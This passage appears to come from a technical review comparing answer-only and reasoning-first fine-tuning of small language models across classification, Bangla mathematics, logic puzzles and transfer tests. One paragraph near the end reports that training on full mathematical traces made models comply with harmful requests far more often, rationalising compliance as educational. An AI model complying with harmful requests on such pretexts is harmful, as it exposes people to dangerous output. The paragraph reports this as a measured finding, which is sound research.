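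$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc} = 0.6730 - 0.8031\times \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{answer-only}}$$

This version predicts a loss of 5 points when answer-only accuracy is 90% and a gain of 51 points when it is 20%. It predicts no difference between the two kinds of target when answer-only accuracy is about 84%.

A correlation of 0.93 sounds stronger than it is, because answer-only accuracy is part of both quantities being correlated. The gain is the reasoning-first score minus the answer-only score, so a low answer-only score automatically raises the gain. Even if the two scores were unrelated and varied equally from task to task, the correlation between the gain and answer-only accuracy would be −0.71.

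Adding answer-only accuracy to both sides of the corrected formula gives a more useful reading:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{reasoning-first}} \approx 0.673 + 0.197\times \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{answer-only}}$$

By this line, the reasoning-first student scores about 71% on a task where direct answers are right 20% of the time, and about 85% where they are right 90% of the time. Its accuracy changes little across tasks, so most of the variation in the gain comes from the answer-only student. This fits the threshold in the theory of carried-forward errors, where reasoning of a fixed reliability helps or hurts depending on how accurate direct answers already are.

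### What goes wrong in the reasoning

To see where the losses come from, Zhu and colleagues collected 100 test questions that the answer-only student got right and the reasoning-first student got wrong. In 75 of them, the reasoning itself was incorrect, with two kinds of mistake.

In 57 cases the reasoning made no sense. In one Winogrande question, Jeffrey watches TV later into the night than Hunter because one of them gets up late, and the student had to choose which one. The student reasoned that Jeffrey stays up because the other person gets up late, and chose Hunter.

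In the other 18 cases the reasoning was sensible but overlooked what mattered for the label. Given a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference, the student wrote that it concerned a company's decisions and chose "Business", but the correct label was "Science/Technology".

Another 23 errors followed trivial reasoning that only repeated the question. When asked to classify "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the student wrote that the question was about the position Willie Davis played in baseball, "so it is about an Entity". The dataset labels this question "Human Beings".

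Only 2 errors came from a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning. In one, the sentence says that Adam was law-abiding, unlike Joseph, so it was surprising that one of them had a restraining order against him. The student correctly reasoned that the order was against the law-abiding man, then answered "Joseph".

The student's answer almost always followed its reasoning, so it rarely recovered when the reasoning went wrong early. Some of the labels are also conventions more than facts. A technology company's conference could reasonably count as business news, and ordinary English gives no reason to class a question about a baseball position as one about human beings. A student trained only on answers can learn such conventions directly from thousands of labelled examples, whereas one that reasons from the ordinary meaning of the words can arrive at a different label.

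This sample contains no questions that the model answered correctly with reasoning but incorrectly without it, so it describes the losses but doesn't measure how often reasoning misleads. In a separate check, replacing the reasoning text with blank tokens returned accuracy on three datasets to the answer-only level, which supports the view that the content of the reasoning causes the damage.

Much of the reasoning may also contribute very little to a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues cut a piece of reasoning off after each token and had the model answer 100 times from that point. The chance of a correct answer mostly fluctuated and then jumped at a single point, rather than rising gradually as the steps accumulated, as they had expected.

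### Classification with newer models

Later research has mostly looked at classification. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) found that prompting large models to reason step by step, without fine-tuning, typically improved their results by only 1% to 3%. Results from fine-tuning are more varied.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest newer test, in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They assembled 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language task and had a commercial model write an explanation for each training example, given the correct label. They then fine-tuned students from the Qwen1.5 family on five of the tasks, with three training runs for each result. At 7 billion parameters, the size of the main student in the work of Zhu and colleagues, students trained to give reasoning first did worse on all five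 tasks than those trained on answers alone. The table orders the tasks by average explanation length, shortest first, and its last column gives the change that the corrected formula predicts.

| Task | Answer-only score | Change with reasoning first | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 87.5 | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Stance detection | 94.4 | −5.1 | −8.5 |
| Topic classification | 94.5 | −3.1 | −8.6 |
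| Chinese linguistics | 76.7 | −10.5 | +5.7 |
| Reading comprehension with common sense | 89.5 | −21.1 | −4.5 |

The formula is roughly right for the three tasks with short explanations and badly wrong for the other two. Zhu and colleagues also found that tasks with longer LLaMA-2 reasoning gained more, but here the tasks with the longest explanations lost the most. The students, teachers and languages all differ, so this doesn't refute the original fit, but a developer shouldn't rely on the formula or on reasoning length without testing it on their own task.

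Shi, Bian and colleagues also compared the other layouts, and the choice made a large difference for the 0.5-billion-parameter student. Answer-only training averaged 73.4, answer-first training 68.1 and reasoning-first training 61.3. Separate-task training scored 77.0 when the answers and the explanations each had their own average loss, but 70.5 when the loss was averaged over all tokens in a batch, which dilutes the loss on the labels. Only the version with separate averages consistently beat answer-only training. On these tasks, explanations could help a student learn if they didn't dilute the loss on the labels and the student didn't have to write them before answering.

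A short explanation after the answer may also avoid the crowding. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of prompt-safety classification with 400-million-parameter models. With LoRA, adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised scores by 4.0 points, while adding a content-free sentence of the same length did not help. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) also reports that, across six conversational datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model classified better when trained on labels with explanations.

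### Reasoning before and after the label

*GenCLS++* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a classification task on which reasoning seemed likely to help. The student model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, had to compare a sentence from a document before and after an edit and name the purpose of the edit. For each training example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long passage of thinking and a shorter explanation. The researchers kept only the examples that DeepSeek-R1 labeled correctly in all three of its attempts.

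They then arranged the same material in three ways. The student that gave the label first and explained it afterwards was right 76.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71.4% when the short explanation came first, and to 57.4% when both the long thinking and the explanation came first. All three students learned from the same examples, so the position and length of the reasoning probably caused the differences.

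In the main experiments, ordinary answer-only training scored 82.7% on this task. Comparisons with that score are less reliable because the filter removed every example that was difficult for DeepSeek-R1, so the reasoning students probably trained on fewer and easier examples. The missing examples may account for some of the 11-point gap between the answer-only student and the one that gave a short explanation first.

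The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct labels and gave an extra reward for the right format when the model had to reason. Starting from the answer-only student, they reached 85.9% with direct answers and 85.6% with a short explanation first. Starting from the student trained on short explanations, they reached only 79.5%.

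After reinforcement learning, writing an explanation before the label barely lowered the score, but starting from imitated explanations still lowered it by about 6 points. An intermediate approach, which trained on answers alone, then on explanations, and then with reinforcement learning, reached 84.0%. The explanations also became shorter during reinforcement learning, so most of the text the teacher had supplied was evidently unnecessary for obtaining the reward.

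### Harmful memes

In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) study images with overlaid text in which the image and the words are harmless separately but harmful together. Working out the combined meaning seems to require reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text as input, either to output a single-token verdict ("harmful" or "benign") or to write an explanation before the verdict.

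The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages the classes with equal weight. The "Reward-trained" column shows results from a follow-up with reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Label only | Explanation and label | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI, the group's own set | 90.0 | 78.4 | 96.9 |
| Facebook Hateful Memes | 60.4 | 61.9 | 78.5 |
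| Harm-C, memes about COVID-19 | 74.2 | 38.3 | 77.0 |
| Harm-P, political memes | 66.0 | 54.3 | 67.7 |

Training on explanations did worse than training on labels alone on three of the four datasets. The label-only figures above come from the paper's table, but its text instead gives 88.4 for MuPHI, 78.0 for Harm-C and 74.5 for Harm-P. Label-only training wins by at least 10 points on all three in either version, so only the size of its advantage is uncertain. The student trained on explanations scored 38.3 on Harm-C, below the 50.0 that the paper lists for random guessing. A student that gave nearly every meme the same label could score that low, which would suggest a broader training failure than a few bad inferences.

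The way the group produced the explanations may have contributed. Three models were each given the correct label and told to argue for it, and a fourth combined their arguments. The explanations were therefore written with the answer known, but the student has to write its own without knowing the answer. In one failure, the image shows a printer producing $100 bills and the text reads "look like a million bucks". The student described both correctly but missed the reference to counterfeiting, interpreted them as a message of financial empowerment and chose "benign". Many of the other errors that Zhu and colleagues collected also contain fluent reasoning that depends on a wrong inference.

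The reward-trained model also explains before it answers, yet it beat the label-only student on every dataset. Saha and colleagues started from the label-only student and rewarded correct verdicts, with a smaller reward for reasoning that a second model judged sound. A student that reasons before giving the label can therefore classify accurately when it learns to do so from feedback on its own attempts. But the group didn't apply reinforcement learning to a student that answered directly, so the gain may come more from the extra training than from the reasoning. *GenCLS++* includes that comparison, and direct answers did just as well.

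Answer-only training has its own drawback when users want explanations. *TLRD* (2026) reports that, in experiments on tables of data, some label-only models achieved competitive results but almost completely lost their ability to explain. When asked for an explanation, they often produced malformed text or just repeated the label.

### The same data with three students

Results can also conflict between students trained on the same task. Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025), in *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, trained three students and found that reasoning helped two and hurt the third. The students answered multiple-choice questions about industrial machines, such as which sensor would detect a particular fault. A larger model, Mistral Large, wrote the reasoning for about 6,200 synthetic training questions. The test was a separate set of 2,667 questions based on international engineering standards.

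| Student | Trained with reasoning | Trained on answers alone | Effect of dropping the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 45.9% | −5.2 points |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 33.0% | −5.2 points |
| Ministral-8B | 44.0% | 51.8% | +7.8 points |

Lin and colleagues describe Llama's loss as moderate and say that Ministral "actually improves slightly", although Ministral's change is the largest of the three. All three students have about 8 billion parameters and learned from the same questions, so model size and task difficulty can't explain why Ministral responded differently.

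The wording of the reasoning affected accuracy about as much as its presence. The group made two more sets of training data, one with reasoning in the style of a reliability engineer and one that asked for step-by-step inductive reasoning. Llama's accuracy ranged from 43.9% to 51.1% across the three styles. The lowest score was below its score with answers alone, so someone who tested only that style would have concluded that reasoning hurt Llama. Ministral did better with both new styles than with the original, reaching 49.4% with one, but never matched its answer-only score. Granite beat its answer-only score with all three styles.

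The test procedure makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers tried four prompts on each student trained on reasoning and reported the highest test score, which favours whichever condition gets more attempts. For Llama and Ministral trained on the original style of reasoning, the best prompt asked for the answer directly. Llama's gain may therefore come mostly from training on the explanations rather than from writing them out at test time.

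### Why task sweeps leave the cause open

Tasks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the conditions under which reasoning helps by comparing them. In the 18-dataset comparison, the four arithmetic datasets require a number, while the other 14 offer a short list of options. A student that can't solve an arithmetic problem has almost no chance of guessing the answer, but on a balanced yes-or-no task it would still score 50% by guessing. Reasoning could therefore add at most 50 points there, less than the 50.9-point gain on GSM8K.

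The training data for arithmetic and classification also differ. Worked arithmetic solutions give a student model intermediate results that bare answers leave out, while explanations of a sentiment label mostly restate the input. The smaller arithmetic sets also require repeated questions to fill 20,000 records. Filtering by final answer catches most wrong solutions to word problems, because they rarely end in the right number. A poor argument about a two-way label often ends in the right label by chance, so more bad reasoning can remain in the classification data.

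Arithmetic tasks combine low baseline (answer-only) accuracy, open-ended answers and a need for several steps, so a correlation over 18 datasets can't show which of these produces the gain. The ARC datasets help a little to separate these factors, since accuracy on them improved even though they are multiple-choice. Coin Flip would help more, because it needs several steps but has only two possible answers. The student follows a series of possible coin flips and says whether the coin ends up heads or tails. Zhu and colleagues used it only as an extra check on their difficulty predictors.

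Changing one feature within a task would be more informative. For example, experimenters could add answer options to GSM8K problems, which would raise the score from guessing without changing the arithmetic. They could also group the problems by number of steps and compare the two students on each group.

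## Matched tests inside and outside the training distribution

Keeping the task and training data fixed while varying the source of the test questions is a cleaner experiment than comparing tasks. Ali and Hossain did this for mathematics in Bangla. Reasoning targets gave no clear gain for three of their four student models on questions like the training data, but raised accuracy by 20 to 28 points for all four on questions from another source.

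### Four students on Bangla mathematics

Ali and Hossain started with 1,455 Bangla problems that already had answers. GPT-5.4 wrote a step-by-step Bangla solution to each one, averaging 54 words. Ali and Hossain discarded or regenerated solutions with the wrong final answer and checked a sample by hand. Removing duplicates and unusable solutions left 1,436 problems: 1,030 for training, 115 for validation and 291 for the in-domain test. The external test used 432 word problems from BanglaMATH, a collection from Bangladeshi school textbooks for grades 6 to 8.

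Each student model had two copies, one trained on bare answers and the other on reasoning followed by the answer. Both copies learned from the same problems with the prompt masked. At test time, both chose the most probable token at each position (greedy decoding), and the same program scored their answers. Only the training target and the length limit differed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

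| Student | In-domain, answer-only | In-domain, reasoning-first | External, untuned | External, answer-only | External, reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.5 | 47.4 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.1 | 44.0 | 58.5 | 37.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 48.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| GanitLLM-4B | 29.6 | 48.1 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 72.1 |

Training on reasoning instead of answers alone lowered in-domain accuracy by 2.1, 3.1 and 5.2 points for the three larger students and raised it by 18.6 points for GanitLLM, which was by far the weakest when trained on answers alone. The three losses are not statistically significant. For Qwen, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 4.8.

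That interval accounts for chance in the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. In a repeat run with a second seed, training on reasoning scored 11.0 points below training on answers alone, which is outside the first run's interval, so reasoning may really have hurt Qwen in-domain. The paper reports no second run for the external test, but the gaps there are at least twice as large as the change between seeds, and they favour reasoning for every student.

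The external gains would mean little if some of the problems had also appeared in training, so Ali and Hossain compared 435 candidate problems with all 1,030 training problems. They found no exact matches and no pairs with a character-level similarity of 0.85 or more. They then replaced all numbers and variables with placeholders to catch problems that differed only in those details. This flagged one pair, but one question was about a least common multiple and the other about a greatest common divisor.

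They describe these looser checks only for the external problems. For their own corpus, they mention removing duplicate statements. Some in-domain test questions could therefore share a template with a training question, which would help a student model that had learned to match questions to answers.

The external problems also weren't harder. Untuned Qwen solved 68.8% of them but only 37.1% of the in-domain problems, and every reasoning-first student scored higher on the external test than in-domain. Qwen's answer-only accuracy barely differed between the two tests (49.5% and 46.5%). Reasoning-first training overtook answer-only training mainly because written reasoning worked much better on the textbook problems.

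BanglaMATH also records how many steps each problem needs, and the advantage of reasoning grows with that number. These are the results for Qwen:

| Steps needed | Problems | Untuned | Answer-only | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 66.9% | 56.6% | 72.4% |
| 2 | 173 | 72.3% | 52.6% | 65.3% |
| 3 | 101 | 66.3% | 25.7% | 62.4% |
| 4 | 12 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 58.3% |

The last row covers only 12 problems, so 16.7% means two correct answers. But the drop from two steps to three is based on far more problems, and the DeepSeek student's accuracy falls similarly, from 50.3% on one-step problems to 22.8% on three-step problems.

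Reasoning-first students wrote 15 to 52 times as many tokens as answer-only students. For the three larger students, the extra tokens did not measurably improve in-domain accuracy. A developer who is sure that users will ask only questions like those in the training data could reasonably train a student like these on answers alone.

### Lost skill or missing working

Answer-only training left three students well below their untuned scores on the external test. Ali and Hossain suggest that this training fits a model to the answer format and problem types of its training data "at the cost of transferable competence". Alternatively, the students may only have stopped writing out their working.

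The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because the untuned models almost certainly reasoned before answering. When asked for a direct answer, untuned Qwen solved 5.8% of the in-domain problems, compared with its ordinary score of 37.1%. After answer-only training, it solved 49.5% directly. Direct accuracy also rose for the other three students. Part of that rise may come from learning the expected answer format, but there is no sign that the training damaged direct answering.

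The missing comparison is an untuned model answering the external problems directly. Without it, the fall from 68.8% to 46.5% combines a change in the model with a change in how it answers. The fall can be split in two:

$$\underbrace{U_{\text{reason}}-T_{\text{direct}}}_{\text{observed fall}}=\underbrace{(U_{\text{reason}}-T_{\text{reason}})}_{\text{lost skill}}+\underbrace{(T_{\text{reason}}-T_{\text{direct}})}_{\text{missing working}}$$

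Here *U* is the accuracy of the untuned model, *T* is the accuracy of the answer-only student, and the subscripts show how each model answers. Nobody measured *T* with reasoning. If the answer-only Qwen scored 65% when prompted to reason, about 4 points of the 22-point fall would come from lost skill and 18 from not writing out its reasoning. If it scored 48%, almost all of the fall would come from lost skill.

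The opposite test, making a reasoning-first student answer directly, would show how much of its advantage depends on writing the steps. If its score dropped to about 46%, training on reasoning would have taught it little that it could use without writing them. Ali and Hossain ran neither test.

The results by number of steps fit fairly well with the explanation that answer-only models do worse because they don't write out their working. On one-step problems, the answer-only DeepSeek student scored 50.3%, against 51.0% before fine-tuning. It fell further behind only on problems that need more working, as one would expect from a network that does a fixed amount of computation before each token. But Qwen lost 10 points even on one-step problems, so fine-tuning may also have removed some of its skill.

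### Prompting answer-only students to reason

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju came close to running the test that the Bangla study lacks in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions and on commonsense questions about short passages, with answers but no reasoning. Then they prompted the tuned models to reason step by step and compared them with the original models given the same prompt.

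After answer-only training, accuracy with reasoning often fell, and it fell most for Llama, the smallest of the three models. On GSM8K, all three did worse than before fine-tuning. The tuned Llama often wrote poor reasoning. Given a patient with eye pain, it repeated step after step that the condition was serious and needed immediate attention. Tests with other adapter sizes and tuned learning rates produced the same decline. Llama also lost accuracy on GSM8K when it answered directly, so the training had damaged it.

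The match with the Bangla experiment is imperfect. Lobo and colleagues trained on medical and commonsense answers and looked for damage in mathematics, whereas Ali and Hossain trained and tested on mathematics. When Lobo and colleagues trained on GSM8K, they used full solutions because they had trouble raising accuracy with answers alone.

A more recent experiment points towards missing working. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that normally think in a marked section before they reply. The training targets explained the answers to chemistry questions but left the thinking section empty. After this training, Qwen3-8B produced a complete thinking section for only 60% of GSM8K problems. It solved 98% of those problems and 80% of all the problems.

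These figures imply that it solved about 53% of the rest:

$$\frac{0.80-0.60\times0.98}{0.40}=0.53$$

Some of the difference may come from which problems the student answered without thinking. But it solved 98% of the problems it worked through, so it had not forgotten how to do arithmetic. The standard format for Qwen3-8B includes an empty thinking section, and training on it teaches the student to reproduce it. When Twist and colleagues masked that section in the loss, the student kept thinking on most GSM8K problems.

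One of their other student models did lose skill. Masking made a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produce a chain of thought more often on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell, even on the problems where it produced one. The targets were also less disruptive than bare answers because they included explanations, and the learning rate was a twentieth of the one in the Bangla study. The fall in the Bangla scores therefore probably comes from both lost skill and missing working, with missing working accounting for more of it on problems of three or four steps.

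Switching reasoning back on can also give a misleading result. *GRADE* (2026) describes a model that labels the quality of a tutor's replies. Turning on its thinking mode made almost no difference before fine-tuning, but after LoRA fine-tuning on the original, unaugmented data, it cut one score from 0.72 to 0.22. The thinking section was empty, and the model wrote out solutions to the mathematics problems instead of giving labels. A low score under a reasoning prompt can therefore mean that the student is no longer doing the requested task, so experimenters need to read the responses as well as score them.

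The closest evidence for the opposite test comes from *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, where two of the reasoning-trained student models did best when asked for the answer directly. However, the paper's multiple-choice questions may have needed less reasoning than a three-step word problem.

### Answer-only training that transfers

The survey by Yu and colleagues cites several studies in which models fine-tuned without reasoning performed or generalised poorly. Experiments with logic puzzles are more favourable to this kind of training. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on only the answers to puzzles with a fixed number of characters, then tested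 them on puzzles with more or fewer.

Training on almost any puzzle size raised accuracy on most other sizes, although the gains were larger on puzzles of up to six characters. Xie and colleagues asked for direct answers both before and after fine-tuning, so they avoided the mismatch in the Bangla comparison. On this fairer measure, answer-only training improved performance outside the training distribution.

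Training on written steps improved generalisation further, but Llama3-8B struggled to learn from them. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. It looks like the case in the theory where no rule available to the learner can reproduce the steps, and the learner does better by ignoring them.

The transfer did not extend to puzzles that redefined knights as liars, where accuracy dropped almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept using the usual meaning of "knight".

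In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of failure in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter students to choose one move at a time on 6 × 6 grids with a single box. The tests renamed the moves, enlarged the grid or added a box. The "varied prompts" columns are for students trained on prompts that used different random words for the four moves. The figures are the percentage of puzzles the Qwen student solved.

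| Test | Answer-only | Answer-only, varied prompts | Reasoning-first | Reasoning-first, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 98 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Moves renamed with numbers | 0 | 89 | 80 | 98 |
| Moves renamed with mixed symbols | 0 | 84 | 22 | 100 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 64 | 53 | 53 | 74 |
| Two boxes | 35 | 33 | 57 | 58 |
| 10 × 10 grid and two boxes | 19 | 9 | 28 | 40 |

The answer-only student trained on ordinary prompts failed completely when the moves were renamed. It could still solve the puzzles, though. When Lin and colleagues gave it the prompt with renamed moves but accepted answers in the original words, it solved 93% of them. The move names had never changed in training, so it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that defined them. Varying the names during training fixed most of this problem without any reasoning text, and the resulting student did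 better than the reasoning-first student trained on ordinary prompts.

Answer-only training also scored higher on the larger grid with one box, 64% to 53%. That exception is weak, because the Llama student scored higher with reasoning on the same test, 60% to 53%. Reasoning was clearly better for both students when the puzzle had a second box.

Training on reasoning had a much larger advantage in a card game where the student must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. When the hand included a number from 14 to 19, which never occurred in training, Qwen solved 2% of the games after answer-only training and 80% after training on reasoning. With five cards, the figures were 0% and 26%. Varied prompts barely helped the answer-only student on these harder games.

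The comparison isn't fully matched. The reasoning came from a model already trained on each game with reinforcement learning, and the reasoning data could include several correct responses to the same question. Lin and colleagues also used the tests themselves to choose which training checkpoint to report, picking the one with the best average. These choices make the smaller differences unreliable, but they can hardly explain a gap between 2% and 80%.

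### New combinations of familiar steps

Synthetic tasks allow tighter control over how the test differs from training. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list. In the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, for example, the longest has three numbers (such as 1, 4, 5). The training lists had 4 or 16 numbers, and the test lists had 10.

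Answer-only accuracy was 97% on the training lengths and 14% on lists of 10. With written steps it was 99.5% and 75%, even though the scoring also required correct intermediate results. Lists of 10 fall between the two training lengths, so the answer-only network failed to interpolate. Even after training on as many as 10 million examples, answer-only networks reached only about 30% on unfamiliar lengths, both on this task and on a path-counting task.

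They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model, to recover linear equations from observed values and use them to compute new ones. In one setting where the test changed the number of variables or equations, the model trained on answers alone fell from 39% accuracy to 2%, while the model trained with steps fell from 100% to 96%. The answer-only model had already failed to learn the task in-domain, so this result is better evidence that it needed the steps to learn the task than that it failed to transfer. Pengmei and colleagues report a similar contrast in sorting, where accuracy on unfamiliar cases was 92% after training with steps and 18% after training without them.

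Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German but has never seen English paired with German. By writing the French first, it can turn the unfamiliar task into two familiar ones. For a task of *T* steps with *k* tokens each, their theorem bounds the error on the final answer. In simplified form, it is

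$$R_{\text{task}}\le C\,k\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(R_i+\Delta_i\right)$$

where $R_i$ is the model's average loss on step *i* in training, $\Delta_i$ is the most that this loss can change between training and test, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

If a problem only combines familiar steps in a new way, every $\Delta_i$ is zero, and reliable steps are enough to keep the final error low. If the steps are unfamiliar, the bound grows and reasoning offers less protection against error. Errors add up over the steps, as in the limit that Wies and colleagues proved. Liang and colleagues construct a task where this accumulation is unavoidable because every mistake reaches the final answer.

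Many school word problems fit the favourable case, since they combine a few arithmetic operations in different orders. The theorem bounds the error of a student that reasons but gives no corresponding result for one that answers directly, so it doesn't show that an answer-only student must fail. The evidence of such failures is experimental. On symbolic sequence tasks, students trained without intermediate steps failed on longer combinations, and reasoning worked well only when the text tracked the current state. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) also reports that training on steps extends accuracy to unfamiliar cases, even if some steps are noisy.

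### Transfer from long reasoning traces

Transfer from one subject to another is harder. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on long mathematical traces and tested science, code and instruction-following. Scores outside mathematics dipped and then recovered over eight passes through the traces. After one pass, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little on some of the other tests and scored lower on instruction-following.

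Response length rose sharply early in training, when the student tried one unproductive approach after another, and fell as accuracy recovered. A developer who stops training before that recovery could wrongly conclude that reasoning data doesn't transfer. For a fixed number of training steps, repeating a small set of examples worked better than going through a larger set once. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on a set of competition problems, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%.

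Transfer also depended on the text used for training. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the same questions with three kinds of target: the full trace, only the short worked solution left after removing the thinking, and human-written solutions of mixed quality.

| Test | Untuned | Full trace | Short solution | Human solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 74.8% |
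| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% |

Training on the human solutions, which often skipped steps, made the model worse on all four tests. Training on written reasoning can therefore cause the kind of loss that Ali and Hossain observed after answer-only training. Ren and colleagues call the short-solution condition "NoCoT", but its targets still contain step-by-step working. The experiment has no answer-only condition, so it shows which reasoning text transfers best but not how training on answers alone would compare.

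With the same data and training schedule, the 14-billion-parameter student improved broadly, and the 8- and 4-billion-parameter students improved less. On every test, the 1.7-billion-parameter student either gained almost nothing or got worse. It also kept writing long responses, which suggests that it had copied the style of the traces without learning to use it.

Training on full traces also made three models comply with harmful requests much more often, while training on short solutions to the same questions caused a much smaller increase. In one analysis, the student justified complying, for instance by calling the request educational, in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 67.3% after training on full traces. All the training questions were ordinary mathematics problems, so screening them for harmful content would not reveal the cause.

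Traces that all reach the right answer can still produce students of very different accuracy. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compares students trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and by gpt-oss-120b to the same set of roughly 500,000 problems. Students trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces had a lower training loss but did worse on tests. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.5% with DeepSeek-R1 traces and 54.6% with gpt-oss traces, while Llama3.1-8B scored 29.5% with DeepSeek-R1 traces and 50.5% with gpt-oss traces. Training for longer and allowing longer responses did not remove the difference.

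The DeepSeek-R1 traces often jumped to a new idea before following the last one through, and the students learned to do the same. Removing the traces that branched most often raised the average score by as much as 3.6 points, even though it left less training data. This study has no answer-only condition either, and all its tests are in mathematics. But its results mean that a comparison using only one teacher can understate what reasoning targets could achieve. With Llama3.1-8B, the choice between two teachers that both answered correctly made a difference of 21 points, about as much as the choice between reasoning and answers alone made on the external Bangla problems.

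## Experiments that move, scramble or blank out the reasoning text

Switching teachers changes the length, wording and content of the reasoning at once. To separate these effects, several groups have made a single change to the teacher's text, by moving it after the answer, shuffling or masking its words, attaching it to the wrong question or replacing it with blanks. Most of these experiments use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which training on reasoning often lowers accuracy. Much of this loss seems to come from making the model write the reasoning before the answer, because the same text usually does no harm, and sometimes helps, when it comes after.

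### One student with two tasks

Hsieh and colleagues designed the separate-task target so that a small model could learn from a large model's explanations without writing any in use. They considered giving the student each explanation as extra input, but then the large model would have to write a new one for every question that users asked. Instead, they trained one student to answer and to explain as two separate tasks, with a loss that adds the two together:

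$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),a_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),r_i\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the student's output for the problem *x*, ℓ measures how far that output is from the target, and λ is the weight on the explanation term. The answer term doesn't contain the explanation *r*, so this loss, unlike the reasoning-first one, trains the student to answer directly.

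The explanations came from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and the smallest student was a T5 model with 220 million. On e-SNLI, this student did better when trained with explanations on one eighth of the data than when trained on answers alone with all of it. It also beat full answer-only training with 25% of the data on ANLI, a harder inference test, 75% on CommonsenseQA and 80% on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP. Explanations also helped T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters. All of these students answered directly, so extra computation at test time can't explain the gains, but they learned from two targets per question instead of one.

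Later gains have sometimes been much smaller. In *Sentiment Reasoning for Healthcare*, Nguyen, Le-Duc and colleagues (2024) trained four models to classify remarks from Vietnamese medical conversations as positive, neutral or negative, and added human-written explanations to the training data. For two models, the explanation was a separate task, and for the other two it followed the label. Accuracy rose by between 0.05 and 1.4 points. A 110-million-parameter classifier that can't write explanations scored 67.5%, higher than three of the four models. Having GPT-3.5 expand the explanations or rewrite them as steps made no clear difference.

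### The same explanation before and after the label

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran an early systematic test of order in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, all below 3 billion parameters, on three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions: CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and QuaRel. A typical question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the explanations, with the correct answer in its prompt.

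Training students to write the answer before the reasoning gave the highest accuracy for every student on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% with answers alone, 67.2% with the reasoning first and 70.9% with the answer first. Across all nine combinations of student and dataset, answer-first students scored 0.6 to 9.0 points higher than reasoning-first students.

Reasoning-first training also beat answer-only training in all nine combinations, which is unusual for tasks like these. Some answer-only scores look low. On OpenbookQA, for example, Phi-1.5 trained on answers alone scored 56.8%, below the much older GPT-2. Wadhwa and colleagues left most training settings at their defaults and report one score per combination, so undertrained baselines may account for part of the gain from explanations.

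The two orders may also differ less than they seem to. One sample explanation opens with "The answer is B because", and a student model trained on such text produces its answer before any reasons, even when the official label comes at the end.

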